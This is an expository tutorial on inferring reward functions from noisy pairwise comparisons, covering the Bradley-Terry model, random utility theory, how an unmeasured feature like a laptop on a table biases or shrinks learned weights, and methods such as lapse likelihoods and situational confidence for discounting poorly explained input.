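# Inferring Rewards from Noisy Comparisons When the Relevant Features Are Unknown

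## Rewards, features and the Bradley-Terry model

A reward function assigns a number to each outcome a machine could bring about, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Programmers can sometimes write the function by hand, as with the score of a video game. But nobody knows how to write one for most of what people want from a household robot or a chatbot, so researchers estimate it from evidence about what people prefer. This is called reward inference, or reward learning. The evidence is often people's judgments about which of two outcomes is better. The standard tool for turning these judgments into a reward function is the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each one as a noisy sign of which outcome has the higher reward.

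Reward inference usually uses features, which are measured properties of an outcome, such as the time it takes. Somebody has to choose these features and can leave out something that people care about. People's answers will still depend on the missing property, so the estimated reward can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. To see why, we first consider the ordinary case, where the list of features is complete and noise is the only problem.

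### Why comparisons

People can pick the better of two robot motions without knowing how to control the robot or score its motions. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues argue in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017) that people find it difficult to demonstrate the motion they want from a robot arm with many joints, and difficult even to say how much numerical reward a motion should get. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh add in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) that people's preferences tend to differ from their demonstrations, so even a competent demonstration can mislead.

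Comparisons are also quick to collect. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had contractors watch pairs of one- to two-second video clips and say which they preferred, call a tie, or decline to compare. An average answer took three to five seconds, and about an hour of feedback was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which it is unclear how to write a reward by hand. But each answer carries very little information, at most one bit.

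### Trajectories, features and linear rewards

In robotics the things under comparison are usually trajectories. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions: where the arm is, what the motors do, where the arm is next, and so on to the end of the task. That is far too much detail to attach a value to directly, so researchers summarise each trajectory ξ by a short list of features φ(ξ) and assume a linear reward, a weighted sum of those features:

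R(ξ) = w·φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + …

The features are the same for everyone, while the weights w describe one person's taste and have to be inferred from the comparisons. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) note that engineers typically code the features by hand, and that a poor set can produce a model that fails to capture the user's preferences at all.

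Take a robot that carries a cup across a table. Suppose that two features matter to its owner: the minutes the trip takes, with weight −1, and the clearance between the cup and the table edge, with weight +2. One unit of clearance is then worth two minutes of waiting. Three possible paths look like this:

| Path | Minutes | Clearance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | −2 + 2 = 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −1 + 0 = −1 |
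| C | 3 | 1 | −3 + 2 = −1 |

Path A's reward is 1 higher than path B's. If the owner never made a mistake, she would pick A every time, and each answer would give the strict inequality w·(φ(A) − φ(B)) > 0. But people waver, misread the scene and change their minds, so the model needs a rule for how often they choose the path with the lower reward.

### From rewards to choices

The Bradley-Terry model gives each option a positive strength s and makes the chance of choosing it proportional to that strength:

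P(A over B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Setting s = exp(R) and dividing top and bottom by exp(R(A)) gives the logistic form:

P(A over B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

In the cup example, the strengths are exp(0) = 1 and exp(−1) ≈ 0.37, so the judge, the person who says which outcome is better, should pick A with probability 1/1.37 ≈ 0.73. The logistic form gives the same number as σ(1). The probability rises to 0.88 at a reward difference of 2 and 0.95 at a difference of 3. B and C have the same reward, so when comparing them she should pick each half the time.

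People differ in how carefully they choose, and many versions of the model include a rationality coefficient β that multiplies the reward difference:

P(A over B) = σ(β(R(A) − R(B)))

With β = 0, the judge is equally likely to pick either option. With β = 3, the judge picks A over B about 95% of the time, and the error rate approaches zero as β grows.

### Where the formula comes from

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, on measuring qualities such as the excellence of handwriting. He supposed that each specimen sets off some unspecified process in the observer, which varies from one occasion to the next, so the better specimen sometimes loses. His model has Gaussian noise. Ernst Zermelo arrived at the strength formula in 1929 while working on chess tournaments, and called its parameters *Spielstärken*, or playing strengths. Ralph Bradley and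 Milton Terry rediscovered the formula in 1952, and it is named after them. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce derived it from the axiom that the relative odds of choosing between two options do not depend on what other options are available.

The Bradley-Terry model's logistic curve follows from noise of one particular shape in the perceived worth of each option, just as Thurstone's curve follows from Gaussian noise. The choice between them seems to matter little in practice. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) reports that the two models usually give very similar fits, and *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) cites earlier work to the same effect.

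Under the logistic curve, odds multiply, and I. J. Good used this property in 1955 to derive the whole model. If a judge prefers A to B at odds of about 2.7 to 1, and B to a fourth path at the same odds, the model implies that she prefers A to the fourth path at about 7.4 to 1. Elo ratings in chess use the same curve with different units, so a reward difference of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points. The property is also a restriction, since people with circular preferences violate it.

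### Fitting the weights

Now the problem runs backwards. The choices are known and the weights are not. Suppose a judge answers n questions. For question i, write ψᵢ for the feature difference, the features of the first path minus those of the second, and let yᵢ be 1 if she picks the first path and 0 if she picks the second. Keep β at 1 for the moment. The model gives the first path a chance pᵢ = σ(w·ψᵢ), so the recorded answer has probability pᵢ when yᵢ = 1 and 1 − pᵢ when yᵢ = 0. If the answers are independent once w is given, their probabilities multiply, and the logarithm of the product is

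ℓ(w) = Σᵢ [ yᵢ log σ(w·ψᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − σ(w·ψᵢ)) ]

This is the log-likelihood of logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, with feature differences as the inputs and no intercept. An intercept would represent a preference for whichever path came first.

To maximise ℓ one needs its slope. The derivative of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), and the derivative of log(1 − σ(z)) is −σ(z). Combining them and applying the chain rule gives

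∇ℓ(w) = Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) ψᵢ

Each answer moves the weights along its feature difference, in proportion to the prediction error. In the cup example, the difference between A and B is (1, 1), meaning one more minute and one more unit of clearance. At the true weights, a choice of A contributes 0.27 × (1, 1) to the gradient of the log-likelihood, and a choice of B contributes −0.73 × (1, 1). A is chosen 73% of the time, so these contributions average to zero. The log-likelihood is concave in w, so every local maximum is also a global maximum.

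The size of the push is 1 − σ(Δr), where Δr is the score of the chosen option minus that of the rejected one. This factor is one half at a tie and rises towards 1 for pairs that the model confidently ranks the wrong way round. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) is therefore not quite right to describe it as largest for pairs that the model scores alike. If a judge accidentally chooses the worse option in a pair with a reward difference of 4, the factor is 0.98. A careless mistake on an easy comparison therefore affects the fit more than an honest answer to a hard one, at least when the feature differences are the same size.

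A small fit can be done by hand. Suppose the judge compares A with B a hundred times and A with C a hundred times, and picks A 73 times in each set. Each estimated reward difference is then the logarithm of the odds, log(73/27) ≈ 0.99. A and B differ by (1, 1), so the weights on time and clearance must add up to 0.99. A and C differ by (−1, 0), so the weight on time must be −0.99, which leaves about 1.98 for clearance. These estimates are close to the true weights of −1 and +2 only because the counts happened to fall near their expected values. With a hundred answers per pair, the weight on time has a standard error of about 0.23. Comparing A with B alone would not have been enough, however many times the judge answered, because weights of −1 and +2 predict the same choices on that pair as weights of −5 and +6. To determine every weight, the data must contain as many linearly independent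 feature differences as there are weights.

### Neural reward models

The reward in the formula can be any function that scores an outcome, not only a weighted sum of hand-written features, and its weights are fitted to the same log-likelihood. Christiano and his co-authors used a neural network that scores each moment of a clip from the observation and the action, and then added the scores over the clip. Their tasks included Atari games, for which they had no hand-engineered features.

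In language models the outcomes are answers to a prompt, and the network that scores them is called a reward model. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction. One takes a trained language model, feeds it the prompt x and an answer y, and reads off the final hidden state, a long vector of numbers h(x, y) that the network computes on the way to its output. A small linear layer turns the vector into one score. Training then minimises the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of chosen and rejected answers:

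loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The score can be written as r(x, y) = w·h(x, y), so the last layer is still a linear reward, but the network computes the features h, and training adjusts them along with the weights w. A hand-coded φ is the special case in which somebody fixes h in advance. Learning h makes the model more flexible but removes some guarantees, since the log-likelihood is no longer concave in all the parameters. The entries of h also lack predefined names like "minutes" or "clearance".

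Lambert calls this the most common kind of reward model, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) agrees. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) trains reward models with the same loss and notes that preference data are noisy and often rely on judgments by language models instead of humans. The older tournament form, in which each item has its own score and there are no features, is also still used. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) fits such scores to a coding agent's competing attempts at the same task, and *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) mentions rankings of language models against one another.

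*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) interprets the score as representing whatever aspects of an answer the annotator happened to use on the sampled answers, and the Bradley-Terry model as a local approximation to a more complicated process. This interpretation also seems right when the features are hand-coded.

### What the choices leave open

Some properties of the reward are not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited comparisons would not determine them. One is the reward's overall level. Adding 10 to the reward of every path leaves every difference unchanged, and so every predicted choice. Christiano and colleagues therefore shift their learned rewards to an average of zero, and *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* re-centres its scores after each round of fitting. With language models, both answers in a pair share a prompt, so one could even add a different constant for each prompt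 without changing the loss. A score of 3 on one prompt and 2 on another therefore gives no good reason to call the first answer better. In the linear case, a feature that takes the same value on both paths of every pair cancels out, so the comparisons cannot determine its weight.

Scale is the more troublesome gap. With β back in the formula, the probability of a choice depends on β and w only through their product, βw. A judge with β = 1 and weights (−1, +2) picks A over B 73% of the time, as does a judge with β = 2 and weights (−0.5, +1), or one with β = 10 and weights (−0.1, +0.2). One could describe the first as caring a lot and choosing noisily, and the last as caring little and choosing precisely, but no set of comparisons of this sort can distinguish them. Estimating w therefore requires fixing either β or the length of w by convention.

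The scale of the weights hardly matters for planning a path, because multiplying them all by a positive number doesn't change the ranking of paths. Biyik and colleagues give this as their reason for restricting w to length 1 or less. But their formula has no separate β, so the restriction also affects the predicted choice probabilities. The cup owner's weights have length √5, about 2.24. If they are shrunk to length 1, the reward difference between A and B falls to 0.45, and the model predicts that she picks A 61% of the time instead of the actual 73%. Adding a β of 2.24 would correct the prediction, and so would measuring the features in smaller units. Without a separate β, the choice of units therefore becomes an assumption about how noisy people are. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) gives each question its own β, which the robot sets before asking, based on which features it expects the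 person to attend to. These values are assumptions in the fit and are not estimated from the answers.

The third gap appears when the judge's choices are too consistent. Suppose the judge compares A with B ten times and picks A every time. The estimated reward difference is the log of the odds, log(10/0), which is infinite. A difference of 1 gives those ten answers a probability of 0.04, a difference of 3 gives 0.62 and a difference of 6 gives 0.98. The likelihood keeps rising as the difference grows, so the optimiser never converges. For tournaments, L. R. Ford showed in 1957 that finite estimates exist exactly when, however the players are split into two groups, somebody in each group has beaten somebody in the other. For linear rewards, there is no finite estimate if some set of weights puts the chosen path ahead in every recorded pair, because each doubling of those weights makes all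 the choices more probable.

The method fails when the judge is perfectly consistent. A single choice shows only which path is better. The model estimates the *size* of a reward difference from how often people contradict themselves about it, so it cannot estimate the size without contradictions.

The usual fix is a ridge penalty, which shrinks the fitted weights toward zero. If the penalty on a reward difference d is d²/2, ten unanimous answers give an estimate of about 1.6 and a hundred give about 3.4. Both estimates are finite, but they depend heavily on the penalty. Christiano and colleagues and *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* both use this type of penalty.

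### Keeping a distribution over weights

A single best estimate hides how much remains uncertain, which is a nuisance if the robot has to decide what to ask next. Many robotics papers therefore keep a probability distribution over the weights. It starts as a prior, and each answer multiplies the probability of every candidate w by the chance that a judge with those weights would have given that answer. Rescaling so that the total is 1 yields the posterior:

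p(w | answers) ∝ p(w) × Πᵢ P(answerᵢ | w)

Suppose the robot considers three candidates for the judge's weights: the true weights (−1, +2), hurried weights (−2, +1) and even-handed weights (−1, +1). Each starts with probability one third. Under these weights, the judge would pick A over B with probability 0.73, 0.27 and 0.50, respectively. If she picks A, the posterior probabilities of the three candidates become 0.49, 0.18 and 0.33. If she is then asked again and picks B, they become 0.31, 0.31 and 0.39. The two answers cancel out as evidence about haste and care, leaving a slight lean towards the even-handed weights, under which the two paths are equally good. If the robot had treated each answer as a strict inequality, it would have ruled out all three candidates.

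With continuous weights, the posterior has no simple formula, so Biyik and colleagues draw a sample of weight vectors from it, and *Asking Smarter Questions* does the same. Both papers also use the sample to choose the next question. They pick the pair of trajectories whose answer has the highest mutual information with the weights, which means it is expected to reduce uncertainty about w the most. From the equal starting point above, asking about A and B yields about 0.11 bits on average. Asking about A and C yields about 0.02, because all three candidates give waiting a negative weight and the answer would probably be the same under each.

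A Gaussian prior centred on zero also does the job of the ridge penalty. The posterior peaks exactly at the ridge estimate, so unanimous answers no longer send the weights to infinity. But the posterior gives no probability to rewards that depend on features outside the model. Its width measures uncertainty about how much minutes and clearance matter, assuming that nothing else does.

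## How a missing feature looks like noise

The Bradley-Terry model gives the chance that the cup's owner picks the path with the lower reward, but it doesn't explain why she would. Economists have an explanation that leads to the same formula, called a random utility model, which is the subject of Manski's *The structure of random utility models* (1977). In this model, she always picks the option that is worth more to her at that moment, but an observer can measure only part of what makes it worth more. A single random term covers everything else, including her lapses of attention and any feature the observer forgot to measure.

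### Deriving the formula from hidden utility

Write the utility of path A as U(A) = V(A) + ε(A). The observed part V(A) is the familiar w·φ(A), and ε(A) is whatever else affects the judge's choice. Train (2003), in *Logit*, describes V as known to the researcher up to some parameters, and ε as a part that the researcher treats as random. The judge picks A when U(A) > U(B), which is the same as

ε(B) < ε(A) + Δ, where Δ = V(A) − V(B)

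Turning this into a probability requires a distribution for ε. Suppose ε(A) and ε(B) are independent and each follows the Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a longer right tail, for which P(ε < t) = exp(−exp(−t)).

Now hold ε(A) fixed at some value t. The chance that ε(B) falls below t + Δ is exp(−e^(−t)·e^(−Δ)). The density of ε(A) at t is e^(−t)·exp(−e^(−t)). Multiplying the two and adding up over every possible t gives

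P(A over B) = ∫ e^(−t) · exp(−e^(−t)(1 + e^(−Δ))) dt

With the substitution u = e^(−t), this becomes the integral of exp(−u(1 + e^(−Δ))) from zero to infinity, which equals 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), or σ(Δ), the Bradley-Terry model. *Discrete choice models*, a chapter on fitting such models in R, gives the same derivation for any number of options. Bierlaire's *Binary choice* gives a shorter one for two options, using the fact that the difference between two independent Gumbel variables has a logistic distribution, whose cumulative distribution function is σ.

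The economist McFadden (1976) states a converse in *Quantal Choice Analysis*. If the unobserved parts are independent and identically distributed, they must be Gumbel (he uses an older name, Weibull) for the formula to hold with any number of options. When people compare only pairs, any noise whose difference is logistic gives the same formula. We can infer little about psychology from the Gumbel shape. According to *Multiple Choice*, a chapter from an econometrics text, people assume it for algebraic convenience, and nobody believes utility really has this distribution.

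The derivation also determines the size of the noise. A Gumbel variable has variance π²/6, so the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 1.81. The observed rewards of A and B differ by only 1, and the unobserved parts favour B by more than that in 27% of draws. If all the unobserved parts are θ times as large, the formula becomes σ(Δ/θ), so the rationality coefficient β is 1/θ. A low β means the unobserved part of utility varies a lot, and irrationality is only one possible reason.

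### Inconsistent judges and ignorant modellers

One possibility is that the randomness is in the judge, as Thurstone supposed. Ask her again and she may give a different answer.

The other possibility is that the randomness reflects only what the researcher doesn't know. Train takes this view in *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*. He writes the choice as a function h(x, ε) of observed factors x and unobserved factors ε, which together determine it completely. He uses probabilities only because the researcher cannot see ε.

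McFadden points out that one subject who draws a new utility function for every choice is formally equivalent to a population of people with different but fixed utility functions, each of whom makes a single choice. He finds the population version appealing because everyone in it is rational in the classical sense. His example is a choice between a bicycle and a pony. If half the people want the pony, their choices will look like coin flips, and a Bradley-Terry fit will put the reward difference at zero, even though most of these people may have no doubt about what they want. Anyone who definitely prefers the pony to one bicycle will almost certainly also prefer it to a second bicycle in another colour. Greene, in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, states the general rule that unobserved differences take "the form of randomness in the model".

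The same equivalence holds with one judge and many situations. Even if the cup's owner has fixed tastes and never makes a mistake, paths may differ in some way that the robot doesn't measure. Two pairs of paths with identical differences in the measured features can then get opposite answers, which the robot will record as inconsistency.

The robot's best choice depends on which explanation is right. Suppose that over many pairs resembling A and B, the owner picks the path like B 27% of the time. If those choices are slips, the robot should always take the path like A. If she picks the path like B because the other would carry her coffee over something she wants to keep dry, then always taking the path like A is wrong about one time in four, and the robot can't tell when. Real answers presumably reflect both causes. People sometimes change their answer when they face the same choice twice,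 which a fixed hidden feature cannot explain. A later section covers ways to distinguish slips from the effects of a hidden feature.

### A laptop on the table

Now suppose there is a laptop on the table, and the owner dislikes having a full cup carried over it. This adds a third feature, which is 1 if the path passes over the laptop and 0 otherwise, with a weight of −3. The robot measures only minutes and clearance. Of the three paths in the original example, only A passes over the laptop.

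| Path | Minutes | Clearance | Over laptop | Reward from two features | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The true reward difference between A and B is −3 − (−1) = −2, so the owner picks A with probability σ(−2) ≈ 0.12. With the correct weights on minutes and clearance, the two-feature model predicts 0.73.

A robot that learns from the owner's answers will infer different weights. Suppose she answers the same two hundred questions as in the earlier fit and picks A 12 times in each set. Both estimated reward differences are log(12/88), or about −2, and the same arithmetic as before gives a weight of +2 on time and −4 on clearance. The robot therefore infers that she enjoys waiting and wants the cup near the edge, when she actually dislikes waiting and wants the cup kept away from the edge.

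These weights exactly reproduce the 12% in both sets of answers, and they correctly predict that she would be indifferent between B and C. But they fail on a new path D, which takes two minutes and has one unit of clearance, like A, and goes round the other side of the laptop. D's true reward is 0, the best of the four. Under the learned weights, B and C score 2, while A and D score 0, so the robot ranks the owner's favourite path joint last.

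With three paths and two free weights, a perfect fit is not much of an achievement. In a larger set of comparisons, the robot sees many pairs with the same feature difference, some involving the laptop and some not. The frequency that it observes is an average:

P(A over B, given the visible features) = average of σ(Δ + H)

Here Δ is the visible reward difference, and H, which varies from pair to pair, is the hidden feature's contribution to the reward difference. McFadden writes an average of this kind for tastes that vary across people. Train, describing the calculation more generally, splits the unobserved part in two, uses an exact formula for one piece, and averages over the other, typically by drawing many random values. H's effect on the learned weights depends on whether it is related to the features the robot can see.

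### When the missing feature is independent of the visible ones

Suppose each path has a one-in-three chance of passing over the laptop, whatever its length and clearance. In two ninths of pairs, only the first path passes over it, and H is −3. In another two ninths, only the second does, and H is +3. In the remaining five ninths, both paths do or neither does, and H is 0. H therefore has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.

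Take pairs with a visible difference of 2, for which the model with the correct weights predicts that the owner picks the first path 88% of the time. The actual frequency is

(2/9) × 0.27 + (5/9) × 0.88 + (2/9) × 0.99 ≈ 0.77

The hidden contributions are symmetric, but their effects on the probability don't cancel. Starting from a probability of 0.88, a contribution of −3 lowers it by 0.61, while +3 raises it by only 0.11 because a probability can't exceed 1. Below one half, the positive contribution has the larger effect. Averaging over the hidden contributions therefore pulls every probability towards one half, which flattens the curve.

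When many small omissions add up, a normal distribution is a more natural assumption for H than three separate values. The average then has no closed form, but there is a standard approximation. One replaces the logistic curve with a Gaussian one that has the same slope in the middle. For Gaussian curves the averaging is exact, since the hidden variance simply joins the noise variance in the denominator, as in McFadden's formula for two options. Converting back gives

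average of σ(Δ + H) ≈ σ(Δ / √(1 + πs²/8))

where s is the standard deviation of H. With s = 2 the divisor is about 1.60, so a visible difference of 2 acts like one of 1.25, and the probability falls from 0.88 to about 0.78. Numerical integration gives 0.775, so the approximation is good here.

Dividing every reward difference by 1.60 is the same as dividing every weight by 1.60, so the robot learns weights of roughly −0.62 and +1.25 instead of −1 and +2. It will probably also find that its model fits the data well. With the laptop as described, the exact frequencies at visible differences of 1, 2 and 3 are 0.65, 0.77 and 0.86. Their log odds are 0.62, 1.21 and 1.83, which lie almost on a straight line through zero, as the Bradley-Terry model requires.

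The ratio of the weights stays roughly the same, so the robot still learns that one unit of clearance is worth about two minutes. But it learns nothing about the laptop, and will carry the cup over it about a third of the time. If the robot fixes the length of w and estimates β instead, the missing feature affects only the estimate of β, and the robot mistakes a careful owner for a careless one.

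Shrinkage causes more trouble when robots learn from several sources. Comparisons collected on an empty table would give full-sized weights, while those collected around the laptop would give shrunken ones. Greene warns that ignoring differences in scale distorts the coefficients. The noise varies even at a single table. When two paths both pass over the laptop, the −3 cancels, so the owner's choice between them is no noisier than if the laptop weren't there. *Dissecting the random component of utility* reviews evidence that the variance of the random part probably varies between people, and even within one person.

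### When the missing feature is correlated with the visible ones

Suppose instead that the laptop is in the middle of the table, so every path that keeps one unit away from the edge passes over it. In all the robot's data, the laptop feature equals the clearance feature. The true reward is then

−1 × minutes + 2 × clearance − 3 × clearance = −1 × minutes − 1 × clearance

The learned weight on clearance is 2 − 3 = −1, so the robot has learned to steer towards the edge. The weight on time is correct, and so is every prediction on paths like those in the data. But if the owner takes her laptop to work, the robot will still carry her coffee along the edge of the empty table, although she no longer has any reason to want that.

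The overlap doesn't have to be perfect. For example, each pair might compare a wide path, with one unit of clearance, to a narrow path that has none and takes equally long. Narrow paths never pass over the laptop, but some wide paths do. The owner's true reward for the wide path is 2 higher than for the narrow path when the wide path avoids the laptop, and 1 lower when it doesn't.

| Share of wide paths over the laptop | How often she picks the wide path | Learned clearance weight |
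|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.88 | 2.00 |
| 25% | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| 50% | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| 75% | 0.42 | −0.32 |
| 100% | 0.27 | −1.00 |

The sign flips at a share of about 62%. At that point the owner picks the wide path exactly half the time, and the robot infers that she doesn't care about clearance, even though the true rewards differ by at least 1 in every pair.

If a hidden feature with weight v rises by a units whenever a visible feature rises by one, the visible feature picks up an extra weight of v·a. Any part of the hidden feature that the visible ones don't predict acts like an independent hidden feature and shrinks the total. The clearance weight is wrong because it includes the weight on the laptop feature, and whether this matters depends on whether the two features stay correlated. Machine learning researchers call a feature like clearance *spurious*, and the section on learned features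 describes experiments with such features.

Economists call this problem endogeneity. In the first twelve chapters of his book, Train assumes that the visible variables are independent of the hidden ones. He covers the correlated case, which is probably more realistic, in chapter 13, added in the second edition. The evidence reviewed in *Dissecting the random component of utility* suggests that the random part of utility is unlikely to be independent of the observed part. Household objects aren't placed at random either; for example, laptops tend to be in the middle of tables for the same reason that cups should be.

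### Why more data doesn't help

More answers would not fix either problem, because neither comes from sampling error. The fit stops changing when the gradient from the previous section, Σ(y − p)ψ, equals zero, which means the prediction errors are orthogonal to every visible feature. If every wide path passes over the laptop, a clearance weight of −1 already makes the gradient zero, so the robot keeps that weight.

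After a hundred comparisons between wide and narrow paths of equal length, the clearance weight has a standard error of about 0.23. After ten thousand, the standard error is about 0.023, but the estimate is still about −1, so the true value of +2 is more than a hundred standard errors away. Unless the prior is extremely strong, a posterior distribution also narrows around −1, so the robot becomes more confident in the wrong answer and has less reason to ask more questions. When the laptop is independent of the visible features, the weights likewise converge to their shrunken values, and the robot becomes confident that the owner is careless.

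A second owner might not care about laptops but truly prefer the edge, with weights of −1 on time and −1 on clearance. She and the first owner would choose with the same probabilities on every pair in which clearance and laptop vary together, so the robot could not distinguish between them from such pairs, however many it saw.

A more flexible reward function of the same two features would not help either. Paths A and D have the same minutes and clearance, so any function of those two features must give them the same score. A network that learns from camera images has an advantage because the images show the laptop, but the network still has to pick it out.

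More *varied* data can help with part of the problem. If somebody moves the laptop at random between questions, the laptop no longer correlates with clearance, and the learned clearance weight becomes positive again, though too small. This works even if nobody knows that the laptop matters. The robot still wouldn't learn the −3 weight, since it has no measurement to apply it to.

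## First view: keep the features and trust poorly explained choices less

A robot that cannot measure the laptop can still avoid learning something false from the owner's answers. On the first view, designers keep the feature list unchanged and have the robot give less weight to any choice that none of its candidate rewards explains well. Those choices then change its beliefs about the reward only slightly.

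The main argument for this view is that no feature list is ever complete. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, argue that every model will miss the motive behind some human actions, whether or not engineers wrote its features by hand. A robot therefore needs a way to handle input it cannot explain, even if somebody is also building it a richer model. Ignoring such input has a predictable result, since the robot carries on as before, while misreading it can push the weights in any direction. The 2018 paper also points out that a single correction gives very little evidence about which of countless possible features is missing. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, add that a robot that keeps enlarging its model to fit new data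 risks overfitting to the most recent data.

### Allowing for lapses

The simplest way to discount a choice is to assume that the judge sometimes answers at random. Suppose she lapses with probability ε, in which case she picks either option with equal chance, and otherwise follows the Bradley-Terry model. If z is the modelled reward difference in favour of the recorded choice, that choice has probability

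(1 − ε)σ(z) + ε/2

This is the lapse likelihood. Christiano and colleagues used it with ε = 0.1, so every choice had a probability of at least 5%.

Differentiating the logarithm of the lapse likelihood replaces the ordinary factor, 1 − σ(z), with a different one:

(1 − σ(z)) × (1 − ε)σ(z) / ((1 − ε)σ(z) + ε/2)

By Bayes' rule, the fraction on the right is the probability that the judge was *not* lapsing, given her answer. The fit therefore multiplies the ordinary step by this probability.

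| z | Ordinary factor | Factor with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| −8 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The two columns nearly agree for unsurprising answers. They separate when the recorded choice looks terrible.

The difference can be large. Suppose the cup's owner lapses on a tenth of all questions. She compares a thousand pairs of equally long paths that differ by half a unit of clearance (a reward difference of 1) and another thousand that differ by three units (a reward difference of 6). On average, she will pick the path with more clearance 708 times in the hard set and 948 times in the easy one. An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit to those counts gives a clearance weight of 1.07, about half the true value of 2, mainly because of the 52 mistakes on easy pairs. The lapse likelihood with ε = 0.1 gives 2.00.

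However, with lapses in the model, the log-likelihood is no longer concave, so an optimiser that starts from badly wrong weights may treat honest answers that contradict them as lapses. The lapse likelihood also doesn't correct for a missing feature that is correlated with a visible one. When every wide path passes over the laptop, the ordinary fit gives clearance a weight of −1.00. With ε = 0.1, the fit attributes some of the owner's choices of the wide path to lapses and gives −1.13, slightly further from the truth.

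### Inferring how far to trust an input

The lapse rate is a constant set in advance, whereas Bobu and her co-authors have the robot infer how much to trust the input from the input itself. They point out that a robot with a posterior over weights compares its hypotheses with each other but never checks whether any of them is correct. They therefore treat the rationality coefficient β as a second unknown and infer it together with the weights. They call the result *situational confidence*.

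In a demonstration, a person guides the robot's arm through a whole task. The robot models the reward of a trajectory as a weighted sum of features, with the weight vector held at length 1 so that values of β are comparable. It assumes that the person picks a trajectory with probability proportional to exp(β × reward). It then computes the probability of the actual demonstration under every combination of weights and β, and updates its joint belief about them.

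If some set of weights makes the demonstration nearly optimal, a high β with those weights makes it very probable, so that combination explains it best. If the demonstration looks poor under every set of weights, a high β makes it very improbable, and the best remaining explanation is a β near zero, at which the person might have picked any trajectory. At β = 0, all weights predict the same thing, so the demonstration provides no evidence for one set over another, and the robot's beliefs about the weights do not change.

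Bobu and colleagues tested this in 2020 with twelve people, who guided a seven-jointed robot arm as it carried a coffee cup from a shelf to a table, over a laptop. The robot's three features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. Its hypotheses covered 19 weight vectors and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100.

When the experimenters asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations led the robot to the right weights with high confidence. Two people moved the cup too close to the laptop, which lowered the most likely β for all twelve demonstrations together to about 1, compared with 100 for one good demonstration. The experimenters then asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a distance the robot could not measure. The robot spread its belief over all the weight vectors at the lowest values of β, as the designers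 had hoped.

Two further set-ups went less well. With a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop. The robot inferred from one of these paths, with high confidence, that the person cared about the laptop. In the other, people had to keep the cup close to the table, a feature that the robot's model included. The ideal path by the robot's measure drops to the table at once, but most people lowered the cup gradually, and a single demonstration did not clearly identify the weights, although all twelve together identified the right ones. A low β can therefore mean that a feature is missing, or only that people pursue a known feature by a different path from the robot's ideal.

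### Corrections in real time

A push on a moving arm calls for a faster method, since updating beliefs over every combination takes too long. Bobu and colleagues described one in 2018. The robot works out how the push u would change its path, and how the new path would change the features it knows. It then searches for the smallest push u* that would have changed those features by the same amount. In the notation of the 2020 version, the estimate is

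β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the price of effort. Take k = 7 and λ = 1. If the person's push has squared size 10 and a push of 9 would have done the job, β̂ is 3.5. If a push of 3 would have been enough, β̂ is 0.5, and the person was probably trying to change something else.

The robot converts β̂ into a probability that its features explain the push, using example pushes whose purpose the experimenters knew. It then multiplies its usual weight update by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with this probability. The structure is the same as in the lapse likelihood, but the evidence is better because the amount of wasted effort gives information about the person's intention that a bare choice does not.

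To check the estimate, the experimenters asked twelve people to push the robot to correct the cup's distance from the table, its distance from their body, or its angle. Afterwards, they computed β̂ with different sets of features in the robot's model. It was significantly higher when the model included the feature the person was correcting (p = 0.0017). Pushes meant to correct a missing feature still noticeably changed the included ones, so a robot that trusted every push would have learned something unintended from them.

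A user study with twelve participants then compared a robot that estimated β with one that kept it fixed. The robot arm either carried the cup too high or held it at the wrong angle, and in half the tasks the robot lacked the relevant feature. Regret was measured as the gap in feature values between the robot's path and the desired one. Estimating β gave significantly lower regret when the feature was missing (p = 0.001) and made no detectable difference when the robot had it (p = 0.9991), so the caution apparently did little harm. Participants also reported less unintended learning when the robot estimated β. The reported p-value for this is 0.0046, although the stated degrees of freedom imply a value nearer 0.02.

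These are encouraging results from a small study. Ten of the twelve participants had a technical background, the experimenters showed everyone the path to aim for, and the tasks involved only a few features.

### The same inference with comparisons

Both papers stop at physical input. The 2020 one lists comparisons among the kinds of feedback to which the approach might extend, and the extension is easy to write down:

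P(A over B) = σ(β w·ψ), with w of length 1

Since only the product βw matters, an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit with unrestricted weights infers β already, as the length of the weight vector.

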